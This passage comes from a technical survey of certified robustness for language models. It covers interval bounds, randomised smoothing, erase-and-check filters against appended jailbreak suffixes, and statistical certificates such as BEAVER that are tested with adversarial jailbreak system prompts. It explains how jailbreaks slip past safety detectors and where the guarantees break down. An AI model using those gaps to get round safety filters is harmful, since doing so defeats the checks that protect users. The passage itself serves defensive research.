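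For synonyms, training on the bound gained only 1.9 percentage points over training against attacks and lost 3.3 points of ordinary accuracy. No review had more than 5,136 versions with up to three synonym substitutions, so a developer could check them all. With typos, the maximum was about 1.4 million, and Huang and colleagues could not check every version with four or more typos. Verifying a review with intervals takes as much computation as two runs of the model, however many edits the claim permits.

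### The cost of filling in the gaps

A region around several words can fail for the same reason as a large ball, because the model may go wrong at a vector between the words. Suppose two interchangeable words have the one-number embeddings −1 and 1, and the margin is

$$m(e) = e^2 - 0.5.$$

Both words are safe with a margin of 0.5, but the midpoint has a margin of −0.5, so no sound verifier can certify the region from −1 to 1. Replacing the box with a convex hull would not help, because in one dimension they are the same interval.

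Treating the two words as separate cases would solve this example, but two cases at each of thirty positions make about a billion combinations.

Jia and colleagues note that the verifier can also draw the box later, at any point before the model combines information from different words. If the model begins by squaring each word's embedding, both embeddings become 1, the box around them is a single point, and the verifier finds the correct margin of 0.5. In a transformer, the box must be drawn before the first attention layer mixes information across positions.

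A third option is to train on the bound, which changes the model so that it also behaves correctly at points between the word vectors. Some of the model's capacity then goes to fixing failures that no user could trigger. This may explain part of the lost accuracy, although Jia and colleagues mention optimisation and loose bounds as other possible causes.

### Regions around whole sentences

Word lists miss most ways of rephrasing a sentence. Casadio and colleagues instead build regions from complete sentences. They generate variants of a sentence, including misspellings, word changes and full rewordings by language models. They then convert each variant into one vector with a sentence-embedding model and enclose the vectors in a geometric shape. Because all the vectors have the same number of dimensions, variants of different lengths fit in the same region.

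However, the verified network is a small classifier of about 10,000 parameters that takes the sentence vector as input. The proof does not cover the much larger model that produces the vectors. The guarantee applies to a new rewording only if that larger model maps it into a verified region, and no one can tell in advance which sentences it will map there.

The embedding gap matters here because usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. Casadio and colleagues measure how many new sentences the verified regions cover by generating further variants of the original sentences and checking how many fall inside.

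With balls, covering more new sentences makes verification harder. Regions built from variants did better on both measures. Casadio and colleagues compared the regions' volumes and attribute part of the improvement to a better size and part to a better shape. The convex hull would fit most closely, but computing it exactly is infeasible in high dimensions, so they use boxes rotated to follow the direction in which the sentences spread. For two sentences at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the upright box is a square, while the rotated box is just the line between them.

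The two test cases are closer to safety applications than film reviews are. One has 6,800 questions related to whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other has 2,917 medical and non-medical queries. Training against the worst points inside the sentence-based regions made networks easier to verify than data augmentation or training against the worst points in balls did. Networks trained with the strongest rewordings were easier to verify on every type of region tested.

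A region may also contain sentences with a different meaning, like the reworded question that was no longer about whether the chatbot was human. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting how often this happens, which they call embedding error, alongside the share of regions verified and the share of new sentences covered. A high verification rate is hard to interpret without the other two numbers, because it may simply mean that the regions are tiny.

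### A region around five paraphrases

Zhang and colleagues enclosed paraphrases in a different way, at the level of individual token embeddings. They took five paraphrases with the same number of tokens. Write $x_t^{(i)}$ for the embedding at position $t$ in paraphrase $i$, and $\bar{x}_t$ for the average of the five. The region contains all points of the form

$$\bar{x}_t + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i \big(x_t^{(i)} - \bar{x}_t\big), \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1.$$

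Setting one coefficient to 1 and the others to 0 gives one of the paraphrases, and non-negative coefficients that sum to 1 give their convex hull. Negative coefficients are also allowed, so the region is larger than the hull. In any coordinate where the paraphrases differ, the region is between 2 and 4.8 times as wide as their range.

These regions have up to 3,500 times the spread of the comparison perturbation ball, which has a radius of 0.002. Inside that ball, both attention heads in the first layer of BERT-tiny reach the maximum on all three tests below, so the tests cannot distinguish them there. The heads do differ on the paraphrase regions. The ranges cover three sets of five sentences.

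| Test | Head 0 | Head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified: the most-attended token stays the same | 43–57% | 0–57% |
| Certified: chosen tokens keep a fifth of the attention | 71% | 14–71% |
| Width of the bounds on attention entropy, in nats | about 0.68 | 0.88–1.41 |

Attention entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention, and narrower bounds mean the verifier can determine it more precisely. Head 0 looks steadier on all three tests. But every percentage in the table is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests each rate comes from only seven token positions, so the differences may not appear in other sentences. The results also concern attention rather than the model's answers.

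Despite its size, a region enclosing five paraphrases covers few prompts. Word lists create exponentially many versions because the word at each position can be chosen independently. In the paraphrase region, the same five coefficients apply at every position, so the region has at most four dimensions in a space with hundreds. It contains the five paraphrases and perhaps some combinations of their edits, but another paraphrase is unlikely to lie in it. The certificate mainly adds information about the vectors between the paraphrases, which may help in comparing two heads but gives little assurance about other users' wording.

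### Bounding slopes and curvature

One can also bound the change in the output with a Lipschitz constant instead of following a box through the network, but a single constant tends to be very large. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) uses a separate limit for each input coordinate and trains the network to keep these limits small. S-GBT stands for Smooth Growth Bound Tensor, a table of limits on the network's second derivatives.

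Let $F$ be one output of the network, and let $\delta_j$ be the change in input coordinate $j$. If $M_j$ limits the size of the first derivatives and $T_{jk}$ the size of the second derivatives throughout the input space, then

$$|F(x + \delta) - F(x)| \le \sum_j M_j |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{jk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k| .$$

A text is certified if no permitted substitution can change the outputs enough to reverse the decision. Bouri and colleagues derive the limits for LSTMs and convolutional networks, and add penalties on $M$ and $T$ to the training objective. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on the Yahoo text-classification dataset, about 23.4% better than an earlier method that penalises only $M$.

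The inequality itself can't explain this gain. If $M_j$ limits the slope everywhere between the two words, the first sum is already a valid bound, and adding the second only loosens it. Suppose the margin is $1 - e^2$, with the original word at $e = 0$ and its substitute at $e = 0.5$. Between them, the slope has magnitude at most 1 and the second derivative has magnitude 2. The true margin at the substitute is 0.75. The first sum alone guarantees a margin of at least 0.5 there, while both sums together guarantee only 0.25.

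Second derivatives would tighten the bound if the first sum used the actual slope at the original word, which is 0 here. The guarantee would then be $1 - 0 - 0.25 = 0.75$, the exact value. As the bound stands, the improvement presumably comes from training, since a network with less curvature may also have smaller slopes. That would be a reason to train this way, but it would not make the method of proof tighter.

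### Prompt sets that suit the method

A continuous region works best for prompts with a fixed length and a short list of similar options at each position. Examples would include a standard instruction with a few interchangeable verbs and adjectives, or a form whose fields take closely related terms. Fields for drug names or cities are a worse fit, because the options may lie far apart and may require different answers.

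The fixed length is more restrictive for current language models than for the 2019 classifiers, which used one vector per word. In a current model, a synonym with a different number of tokens needs a separate region. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions to future work because their boxes only let the word at each position vary.

Long lists of substitutions can be certified at positions that don't affect the model's output. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, and let an attacker replace every word between them with any word in the vocabulary. The sequences had three to ten words, and the verifier certified all 1,000 test cases. This was possible because the correct answer never depended on the middle words, but in most prompts those words do matter.

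This approach also limits which models can be certified. With ordinary training, the IMDB classifiers had certified accuracies of at most 0.8%, so a developer can't expect to certify an existing model this way. Among the methods that Casadio and colleagues survey, those that enclose word changes in a region and propagate intervals all used networks of about 100,000 parameters, while methods based on random word substitution had been used on models with about a billion. Researchers have mostly used enclosing regions to certify classifiers, which give one label per text. In 2019, Jia and colleagues considered it an open question whether interval bounds could be useful for models that generate text, such as translation systems.

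## Certificates for inserted, deleted and replaced tokens

Enclosing word substitutions in a continuous region requires access to the model's weights. Another approach treats the model as a black box. The developer runs it on many altered copies of each prompt and combines the answers. A counting argument then bounds how much a few token edits can change the combined answer, however the model behaves on each copy.

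### A vote over altered copies

In the simplest form of randomised smoothing for text, a program replaces each token of a prompt with a blank, independently and with probability $\beta$, and the model classifies the result. The program repeats this many times, and the smoothed classifier outputs the label that the model chose most often.

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and an attacker changes the two-token review "dull film" to "slow film". Four patterns of blanks are equally likely:

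| Tokens blanked | Copy of "dull film" | Copy of "slow film" |
|---|---|---|
| None | dull film | slow film |
| First | (blank) film | (blank) film |
| Second | dull (blank) | slow (blank) |
| Both | (blank) (blank) | (blank) (blank) |

Whenever a blank covers the changed word, the two copies are identical, so the model gives them the same label. Only the other two patterns can change the vote, so a label can lose at most half of the votes.

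The general bound follows in the same way. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a random copy of prompt $x$ gets a particular label, and let $x'$ differ from $x$ at $d$ positions. The blanks cover all $d$ positions with probability $\beta^d$. Votes from copies that leave a changed token visible make up at most $1 - \beta^d$ of the total. Every other vote for the label occurs equally often for $x'$, so

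$$p(x') \ge p(x) - (1 - \beta^d).$$

For example, if $\beta = 0.9$ and the label wins 98% of the votes on the original prompt:

| Replaced tokens | Votes the label must keep |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% |
| 2 | 79.0% |
| 4 | 63.6% |
| 6 | 51.1% |
| 7 | 45.8% |

The label therefore keeps its majority under any six replacements, including replacements by unrelated words. However, the model has to predict the right label from about a tenth of the tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$ the task is easier, but the label can lose half the votes after a single replacement, so no majority can be certified.

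Nobody can compute $p(x)$ exactly for a long prompt, because the number of patterns grows exponentially with its length. The developer estimates $p(x)$ from random copies and uses a lower confidence limit in the bound, so each certificate has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

### Random synonyms

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied smoothing to the synonym attacks that interval methods had addressed a year earlier. Instead of blanking words, they replaced each word $w$ at random with a member of a set $P_w$ of up to 100 related words. An attacker who swaps $w$ for a synonym $w'$ changes this set to $P_{w'}$. If the two sets have the same size and share a fraction $q$ of their members, a random draw is unaffected with probability $q$. Changing several words with overlaps $q_1, \dots, q_R$ therefore moves any label's share of the votes by at most

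$$1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_R .$$

Four changed words with overlaps of 0.95 can move a share by at most 0.185. The winner may lose this much while a rival gains it, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 0.37.

At first sight this bound looks useless for film reviews, because the attacker may change every word. It works because many overlaps equal 1. To build the sets, Ye and colleagues followed chains of synonyms, and if a whole connected group had fewer than 100 words, every word in it received the entire group. Swapping two members of such a group leaves the distribution of copies exactly as it was. Only words from larger groups cost any votes. Raising the limit on the size of the sets makes more swaps free but garbles the text, as these results for a convolutional network on IMDB show:

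| Size limit | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

The method needs only the model's outputs, so Ye and colleagues could apply it to BERT, which was too large for interval bounds. They certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. Without smoothing, BERT classified 91% correctly, but an existing attack cut this to 20.1%. Results on a task using Amazon text were much weaker, at 24.9% with the convolutional network, though the interval method reached only 14.0%.

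### Insertions and deletions

Replacing tokens with blanks or synonyms preserves a prompt's length, so these bounds don't cover an attacker who adds or removes tokens. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead deletes tokens at random, which protects against insertions, deletions and replacements. Let $p$ be the probability of deleting each token and $\mu$ the winning label's share of the votes.

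- **The attacker inserts $r$ tokens.** With probability $p^r$ the random deletion removes all of them, and what remains follows the same distribution as a copy of the original. The label keeps at least $p^r \mu$.
- **The attacker deletes $r$ tokens.** Copies of the original also lose these tokens with probability $p^r$. The label keeps at least $1 - (1 - \mu)/p^r$.
- **The attacker replaces $r$ tokens.** As with blanks, the label keeps at least $\mu - (1 - p^r)$.

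With $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.98$, a majority remains after 6 insertions, 30 deletions or 6 replacements, and after any mixture of up to 6 edits.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where attackers edit the bytes of a program to disguise it. They certified 91% accuracy against any 128 edits using about a thousand model queries per program, whereas checking every edited version would take over $10^{308}$ queries.

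Certified radii this large are unlikely for short prompts. Under a plain majority vote, a radius of 128 requires a deletion probability of at least 99.46%, which leaves about one byte in 185. A program with hundreds of thousands of bytes may still be recognisable from the remaining bytes, but about 90% of the copies of a 20-token prompt would be empty.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate depend on the text's length, because longer texts tolerate more deletion. This makes the proof harder, since inserting a token changes the deletion rate for all the others. The bound depends only on the winning label's share of the votes, the lengths of the two texts, and the length of the longest token sequence that deletions can produce from both. On four language tasks, the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. For a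 100-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000, a factor of $10^{30}$ amounts to only about five more edits, because each further replacement multiplies the number of texts by roughly half a million.

### Smoothing a safety detector

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied smoothing to current language models. They describe how one could smooth a model's responses by sampling altered prompts and having an oracle judge each response, but they consider useful certificates difficult to obtain this way. They instead certified safety detectors, which they made by instructing a language model to classify prompts as harmful or not.

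A token can be altered by replacing it with a blank or with a random other token from the vocabulary. If both methods give the same share of votes, random replacement certifies at least as many edits as blanks, unless the chance of altering a token is extremely close to 1. The difference is small with a realistic vocabulary. Both bounds are proven to be the best possible when the share of votes is the only thing known about the detector.

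Their test set was 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Each token had a 10% chance of alteration. The average number of replaced tokens they could certify was:

| Detector | Blanks | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

For these certificates, Chen and colleagues flag a prompt if at least about one in 22,000 of its copies is flagged (a threshold of 0.000046). A majority vote could never be certified, because with 10% of tokens blanked, one replaced token can change 90% of the votes. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six representative cases, the average radius fell to zero.

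Even at the low threshold, the method can certify at most four replacements. If a detector flagged every one of a million blanked copies, the guaranteed share after $d$ replacements would be just under $0.1^d$, which exceeds the threshold for $d = 4$ but not for $d = 5$.

A low threshold also makes false alarms more likely, since a harmless prompt avoids rejection only if almost none of its copies look harmful. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using harmless prompts from an existing benchmark, but they note that this does not independently estimate the false-alarm rate.

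The method also takes a lot of computation, since each certificate used a million copies of one prompt. Using 10,000 instead would have lowered the average radius for blanks from 1.64 to 1.39 in the six cases. Everyday use would be slow too. If the flagged share of a prompt's copies were exactly at the threshold, the system would need about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flagged copy.

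For attacks that append text, the first ten tokens of the request were left unaltered, padding was added at the end, and each token after the first ten was altered with probability 0.25. The average radius for Llama 3 8B rose to 6.57 with blanks and 6.41 with random tokens. These figures count replacements within the altered region and don't guarantee that the detector catches every six-token suffix.

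A larger radius is not always desirable. If a request is harmful only because it names both an action and a target, replacing those two tokens can make it harmless, and a good detector should stop flagging it. Chen and colleagues estimate from their own annotations that a perfect detector would have an average radius of 2.12 on these requests, so GPT-4o's 2.02 leaves little room for improvement. There is more room on longer prompts. When they repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.60, while the certified radius for Llama 3 8B reached only 6.84 with 25% blanks.

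### Checking that altered copies keep their meaning

Blanking many words makes a text hard to classify, so several methods repair each copy before the vote. SelfDenoise asks a language model to fill in the blanks, but the model may choose words that change the meaning. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, add a check on the repaired copies. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of them.
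2. The program selects some of these words at random and replaces them with synonyms from a dictionary and from lists of words with similar embeddings.
3. It converts each copy into a vector, groups similar vectors and discards all copies outside the largest group.
4. The model classifies the remaining copies, and the majority label wins.

Wang and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT-3.5 on film reviews, news articles and school mathematics problems. They used 2,000 examples from each dataset and 1,000 copies of each example. The table gives the average number of certified word replacements. RanMASK is plain smoothing with blanks. All the methods started from the same shortened inputs.

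| Method | SST-2 (reviews) | AG News | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise, mainly because looking up a synonym is much cheaper than querying a language model.

The larger radii depend on assumptions that plain smoothing does not need. If the program leaves exactly $s$ of $n$ words unaltered, the chance that at least one of $d$ changed words is among them is

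$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

The usual argument certifies a label if its lead exceeds $2\Delta$. CluCERT requires only $2\gamma\Delta$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how reliably the synonyms preserve the meaning. Suppose the program leaves 3 of 10 words unaltered and the winning label leads by 0.9. For two changed words, $2\Delta$ is 1.07, so the usual argument cannot certify the label. Setting $\gamma = 0.8$ lowers the requirement to 0.85, so CluCERT certifies the label from the same votes. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 therefore needs its own proof for the specific model and synonyms.

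Replacing a word with a blank hides which word the attacker chose, but replacing it with a synonym may reveal that choice. The copies of the two texts may then differ even when the program has replaced every changed word. Ye and colleagues handled this by measuring the overlap between synonym sets.

The grouping step raises similar doubts. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping increases the radius if it raises the winning label's share and lowers the other labels' shares. But the largest group may change when the prompt is edited, and the proof for plain smoothing does not cover votes selected this way. Finally, the radius applies to the shortened input. Changing one word in the user's text could lead the language model to keep different words, which might count as several edits after shortening. For these reasons, the CluCERT radii are weaker evidence than the same radii from plain smoothing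 would be.

### Erase-and-check

Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request intact and add text that tricks the model into answering it. *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this property, which smoothing does not use. Removing exactly the added tokens would recover the request. The defender doesn't know which tokens were added, but can try every possibility up to some limit.

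For text added at the end of a prompt, the erase-and-check procedure runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system rejects the prompt. Suppose an attacker appends five tokens to a harmful request and $d$ is 20. The version with five tokens erased is the original request, so the system rejects the prompt whenever the filter would flag the request on its own.

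Write $h(x) = 1$ if the filter flags prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise, and define $E(x)$ in the same way for erase-and-check. For every harmful prompt $x$ and every addition $a$ of at most $d$ tokens, $E(x + a) \ge h(x)$. This holds even for the worst addition to each prompt, so averaging over a distribution $D$ of harmful prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\min_{|a| \le d} E(x + a)\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[h(x)\big].$$

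The left side covers more attacks than anyone could test, including ones not yet invented. The right side is the filter's accuracy on clean harmful prompts, which a developer can estimate from a sample without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, this accuracy was 92% on 520 AdvBench prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, it was 100% on the harmful prompts held back for testing.

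The figure does not fall as $d$ grows, because the proof requires only that one of the shortened versions be the original. A majority vote over the same versions would be much weaker, since Kumar and colleagues prove that it can't certify additions longer than $d/2$. With 20 erasures, it would protect against at most 10 added tokens.

The proof applies only when the added text leaves the original tokens unchanged. If an attacker's text directly follows the last word of the request, the tokenizer may merge characters from both into one token, and erasing whole tokens may then fail to recover the original. The guarantee also excludes replacements, because if an attacker swaps a revealing word for a euphemism, erasing tokens won't recover the original request.

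### False alarms and the number of checks

Since a single flagged version is enough to reject a prompt, false alarms on harmless prompts become more likely as the number of versions grows. For example, erasing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves a question about building a bomb, which the filter may flag. If each check had an independent 0.3% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject about 6% of harmless prompts, and 511 checks would reject about 78%. Real errors on similar versions tend to occur together, so the increase should be slower.

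The number of versions depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 35-token prompt, counting the prompt itself:

| Permitted addition | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 103 | 511 |
| Scattered anywhere | 7,176 | 29 billion |

Kumar and colleagues measured false alarms on harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, which averaged about 15 tokens. With Llama 2 and additions of up to 30 tokens at the end, the system accepted at least 94% of the prompts and took at most 1.5 seconds per prompt on one A100 processor. Accuracy fell faster when they allowed a block of added tokens anywhere in the prompt. They tested such blocks only up to 12 tokens, and scattered additions only up to three tokens.

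DistilBERT did better partly because its training data included shortened harmless prompts labelled as harmless. When checking for an inserted block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt, it accepted over 99% of harmless prompts, in under half a second each. If this training had made the filter miss harmful requests, its accuracy on clean harmful prompts would have been lower. But modern prompts often include long documents, and covering even a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 2,000-token prompt requires almost 40,000 checks.

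Checking a random selection of the shortened versions takes much less computation. Kumar and colleagues detected over 90% of prompts from one well-known attack while checking 20% of the versions. This is a test result rather than a guarantee, because the selection may leave out the version with exactly the attacker's tokens removed.

### From edited prompts to a distribution

These guarantees all apply to the whole procedure, not to the model inside it. A developer who certifies a smoothed detector but deploys the plain one to save time has no certificate. The difference can be large. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 20-token suffix reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%. A certified filter in front of such a model would reject most of these prompts, but it would not make the model safer on those the filter let through.

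Each set of edits is still centred on one prompt, so a certificate for "How do I pick a lock?" does not cover "I've lost my key and need to get in". Chen and colleagues' certificates each hold with 99% confidence, so if 50 prompts are certified separately, the chance that all 50 certificates are correct is only guaranteed to be at least 50%.

The averaging step that extends erase-and-check to a distribution of prompts also works for smoothing. Let $C(x) = 1$ if the smoothed system labels $x$ correctly and has a valid certificate for up to $r$ edits, and $C(x) = 0$ otherwise. The average of $C$ over the distribution is then a lower bound on the share of prompts that the system labels correctly after any $r$ or fewer edits. For both methods, a developer can estimate the average from prompts sampled from the distribution and attach a confidence interval, but smoothing takes far more computation.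 For 1,000 prompts, erase-and-check needs 1,000 runs of the filter, while smoothing with a million copies per prompt needs a billion runs of the detector.

The sample must also come from the distribution that the claim covers. To estimate the 92% figure for Llama 2, Kumar and colleagues drew 60,000 samples from the same 520 prompts. The repeated draws average out the randomness in the filter's answers, which makes the figure precise for those prompts, but they add no evidence about other harmful requests.

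## Certifying sampled prompts and bounding the rest statistically

A developer who can verify one prompt at a time can extend the result to a distribution of prompts by verifying a random sample from it. The proofs cover only the sampled prompts, and a confidence bound limits how common failures can be among the others.

### The procedure

1. Fix the model, the prompt distribution $D$, the property, the verifier and its settings (such as the radius and the time limit), the sample size $n$, and the acceptable probability of error $\alpha$.
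2. Draw $n$ prompts independently from $D$.
3. Run the verifier on each prompt.
4. Count the number $k$ of prompts that it certifies. Every other outcome counts against the claim, including "unknown" and running out of time.
5. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound from $k$ and $n$.

The bound comes from a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. It is the success probability $L$ at which $k$ or more successes in $n$ independent trials would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$:

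$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} L^j (1-L)^{n-j} = \alpha .$$

If the true success probability were below $L$, a count as high as $k$ would be even less likely. When the verifier certifies every prompt, only the term $L^n$ remains, so $L = \alpha^{1/n}$. With 300 certificates out of 300 and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is $0.05^{1/300} = 0.990$. The developer can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the property holds for at least 99.0% of the distribution. Other counts give:

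| Certified, out of 300 | Lower bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 99.0% |
| 299 | 98.4% |
| 295 | 96.5% |
| 270 | 86.7% |
| 240 | 75.8% |
| 150 | 45.1% |

The proof takes two lines. Let $V(x) = 1$ if the verifier certifies prompt $x$ and $S(x) = 1$ if the property holds for $x$, with both equal to 0 otherwise. Write $v$ and $s$ for their averages over $D$, so that $s$ is the true share. Then

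$$V(x) \le S(x) \ \text{ for every } x, \ \text{ so } \ v \le s ;$$

$$k \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, v), \ \text{ so } \ \Pr[\,L \le v \le s\,] \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

The first line is the definition of a sound verifier. The second is the Clopper-Pearson guarantee, which holds for every $n$ and $v$ without approximation.

Leaving out the inconclusive cases would invalidate the proof. Suppose the verifier certifies 240 prompts and runs out of time on 60. A developer who discarded the 60 would report 240 successes out of 240, which gives a bound of 98.8%. But the property may fail on all 60, so the correct bound counts them as failures and is 75.8%.

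### One distribution certificate from many local ones

The per-prompt verifier can be one that checks every perturbation in a ball around the prompt. The distribution certificate then guarantees that, for at least a share $L$ of the prompts in $D$, the model is robust to every perturbation within the ball's radius.

Zhang and colleagues' certificates for heads 0.3 and 0.4 of GPT-2 small succeeded on all 60 of their name sentences at a radius of 0.001 and on 54 at 0.002. If the sentences were independent draws from a template, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the heads keep their targets on at least 95.1% of the template's sentences at a radius of 0.001 and at least 81.2% at 0.002.

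The required sample size does not depend on the number of prompts in the distribution. Certifying every eight-token sequence is infeasible, but certifying 300 random ones would take three and a half minutes at BERT-tiny's 0.7 seconds per certificate.

A loose verifier weakens the claim, and more samples cannot fix this. Suppose the property holds for 90% of prompts but the verifier can prove it for only 40%. A sample of 300 with 120 certificates gives a lower bound of about 35%, and a million samples would raise it only to about 40%.

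If the claim concerns only the model's fixed answer to each prompt, running the model once per prompt can replace the verifier. Proofs help when the claim for each prompt covers too many cases to run, such as every vector in a ball, every permitted edit or every possible response.

The per-prompt certificates may themselves have a small chance of error, as with randomised smoothing. If the verifier wrongly certifies a bad prompt with probability at most $\eta$, using fresh randomness each time, then $v \le s + \eta(1 - s)$, and therefore

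$$s \ge \frac{v - \eta}{1 - \eta} .$$

With $\eta = 1\%$, a lower bound of 90% on $v$ gives a lower bound of 89.9% on $s$. The distribution certificate does not require every per-prompt certificate to be correct, so the errors don't add up across the sample.

### Sampling responses without verifying them

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the statistical step without a per-prompt proof. Its method, LLMCert-B, tests whether a model treats demographic groups differently. Each sample is a small set of prompts that are identical except for the group they mention. LLMCert-B puts the same random prefix in front of every prompt in the set, and a detector compares the model's responses.

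They drew the prefixes in three ways:

- **Random tokens:** a fixed number of tokens, each drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.
- **Mixed jailbreaks:** the instructions of one well-known jailbreak in their original order, with instructions from other jailbreaks inserted at random and a few tokens replaced by random ones.
- **Noisy embeddings:** the embeddings of the same jailbreak, with uniform random noise added to every entry.

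The noisy prefixes require a model that accepts embeddings as input, while the other prefixes also work through a commercial interface. The noisy prefixes are random points in a perturbation ball around the jailbreak, so the result describes typical points in the ball, whereas a certificate for the whole ball would have to cover the worst point.

Chaudhary and colleagues computed a separate certificate for each method of drawing prefixes and each prompt set, using 250 sets about professions and gender and 48 about racial stereotypes. Each certificate used 50 samples and a 95% confidence level. On the profession prompts, Vicuna-7B gave unbiased responses 99.9% of the time with no prefix and 89.4% with the original jailbreak. The average bounds on the probability of an unbiased set of responses were 0.93–1.00 with random tokens, 0.90–0.99 with mixed jailbreaks and 0.73–0.89 with noisy embeddings.

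The figure for random tokens is the best possible with 50 samples. If all 50 are unbiased, the two-sided 95% confidence interval has a lower bound of $0.025^{1/50} = 0.93$. Random prefixes therefore caused almost no detectable bias, but the certificates cannot rule out a bias rate of a few per cent.

These certificates apply to the average over prompts and responses. They don't bound the chance of bias for any particular prefix, because the model may answer the same prompt differently next time. Chaudhary and colleagues chose this approach because existing verifiers need access to the model's weights and lose too much precision on large models.

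### Branch-and-bound over responses

*BEAVER* adds a proof for each sampled prompt that bounds the probability that the response satisfies an oracle. It searches a tree of possible responses, where the root is the empty response and each branch adds a token. The probability of a partial response is the product of the model's probabilities for its tokens.

At each step, the program takes the most probable unresolved item. If it is a partial response, one forward pass of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. If it is a complete response, the oracle accepts or rejects it. The lower bound is the total probability of the accepted responses, and the upper bound is one minus the total probability of the rejected ones.

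In an example from the paper, a user asks a toy model for a command that lists all files in a directory. The oracle rejects any command containing "rm" or "chmod", or the name of the system's password file. The search resolves four complete responses:

| Response | Probability | Verdict | Forward passes so far | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | accepted | 3 | 0.30–1.00 |
| ls | 0.18 | accepted | 3 | 0.48–1.00 |
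| echo ~ | 0.10 | accepted | 7 | 0.58–1.00 |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | rejected | 8 | 0.58–0.91 |

The search stops here because each unresolved item has a probability below the chosen tolerance of 0.08. Together, these items account for the remaining 0.33 of the probability. If the program rejects a partial response as soon as it contains a forbidden word, the upper bound falls to 0.83 and the search needs three fewer forward passes.

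Each forward pass in this search gives exact probabilities, apart from rounding, so the search doesn't need the loose boxes around tokens that branch-and-bound over prompts uses. The only uncertainty comes from branches the search has not followed, and their total probability is known.

The number of forward passes is also bounded. The probabilities of partial responses of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than $1/\epsilon$ of these responses can have a probability above a tolerance $\epsilon$. For responses of up to 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, that means fewer than 32,000 forward passes. *BEAVER* proves that no search that expands one partial response per forward pass can reach the tolerance in fewer steps.

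### Results over prompt distributions

The developers tested five open-weight models on three tasks. In the privacy task, the model is prompted for a person's email address, and the oracle rejects any response containing one of 3,294 addresses from the Enron emails. In the coding task, the model continues a C or C++ program, and the oracle applies a set of rules for insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence, and a classifier scores the result.

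Each prompt combines one of 32 to 50 base requests with an adversarial system prompt, which a program assembles from jailbreak personas and instructions. For each task, 300 prompts were drawn independently before any were verified. A prompt is risky if the model has more than a 10% chance of violating the oracle, and safe otherwise. If the bounds on that chance fall on both sides of 10%, the prompt remains undecided. The table gives 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals for the share of prompts that the search certifies as risky.

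| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8% | 29.0–40.0% | 13.8–22.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1% | 33.4–44.8% | 90.3–96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7% | 34.4–45.8% | 83.0–90.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1% | 27.1–37.9% | 25.8–36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1% | 45.9–57.4% | 89.5–95.6% |

For every model, at least 42% of the privacy prompts, at least 27% of the coding prompts, and about 14% or more of the toxicity prompts are risky. The privacy intervals all overlap, so this test does not show that any model leaks less than another. On toxicity, the two Qwen3 models are clearly less risky than the other three.

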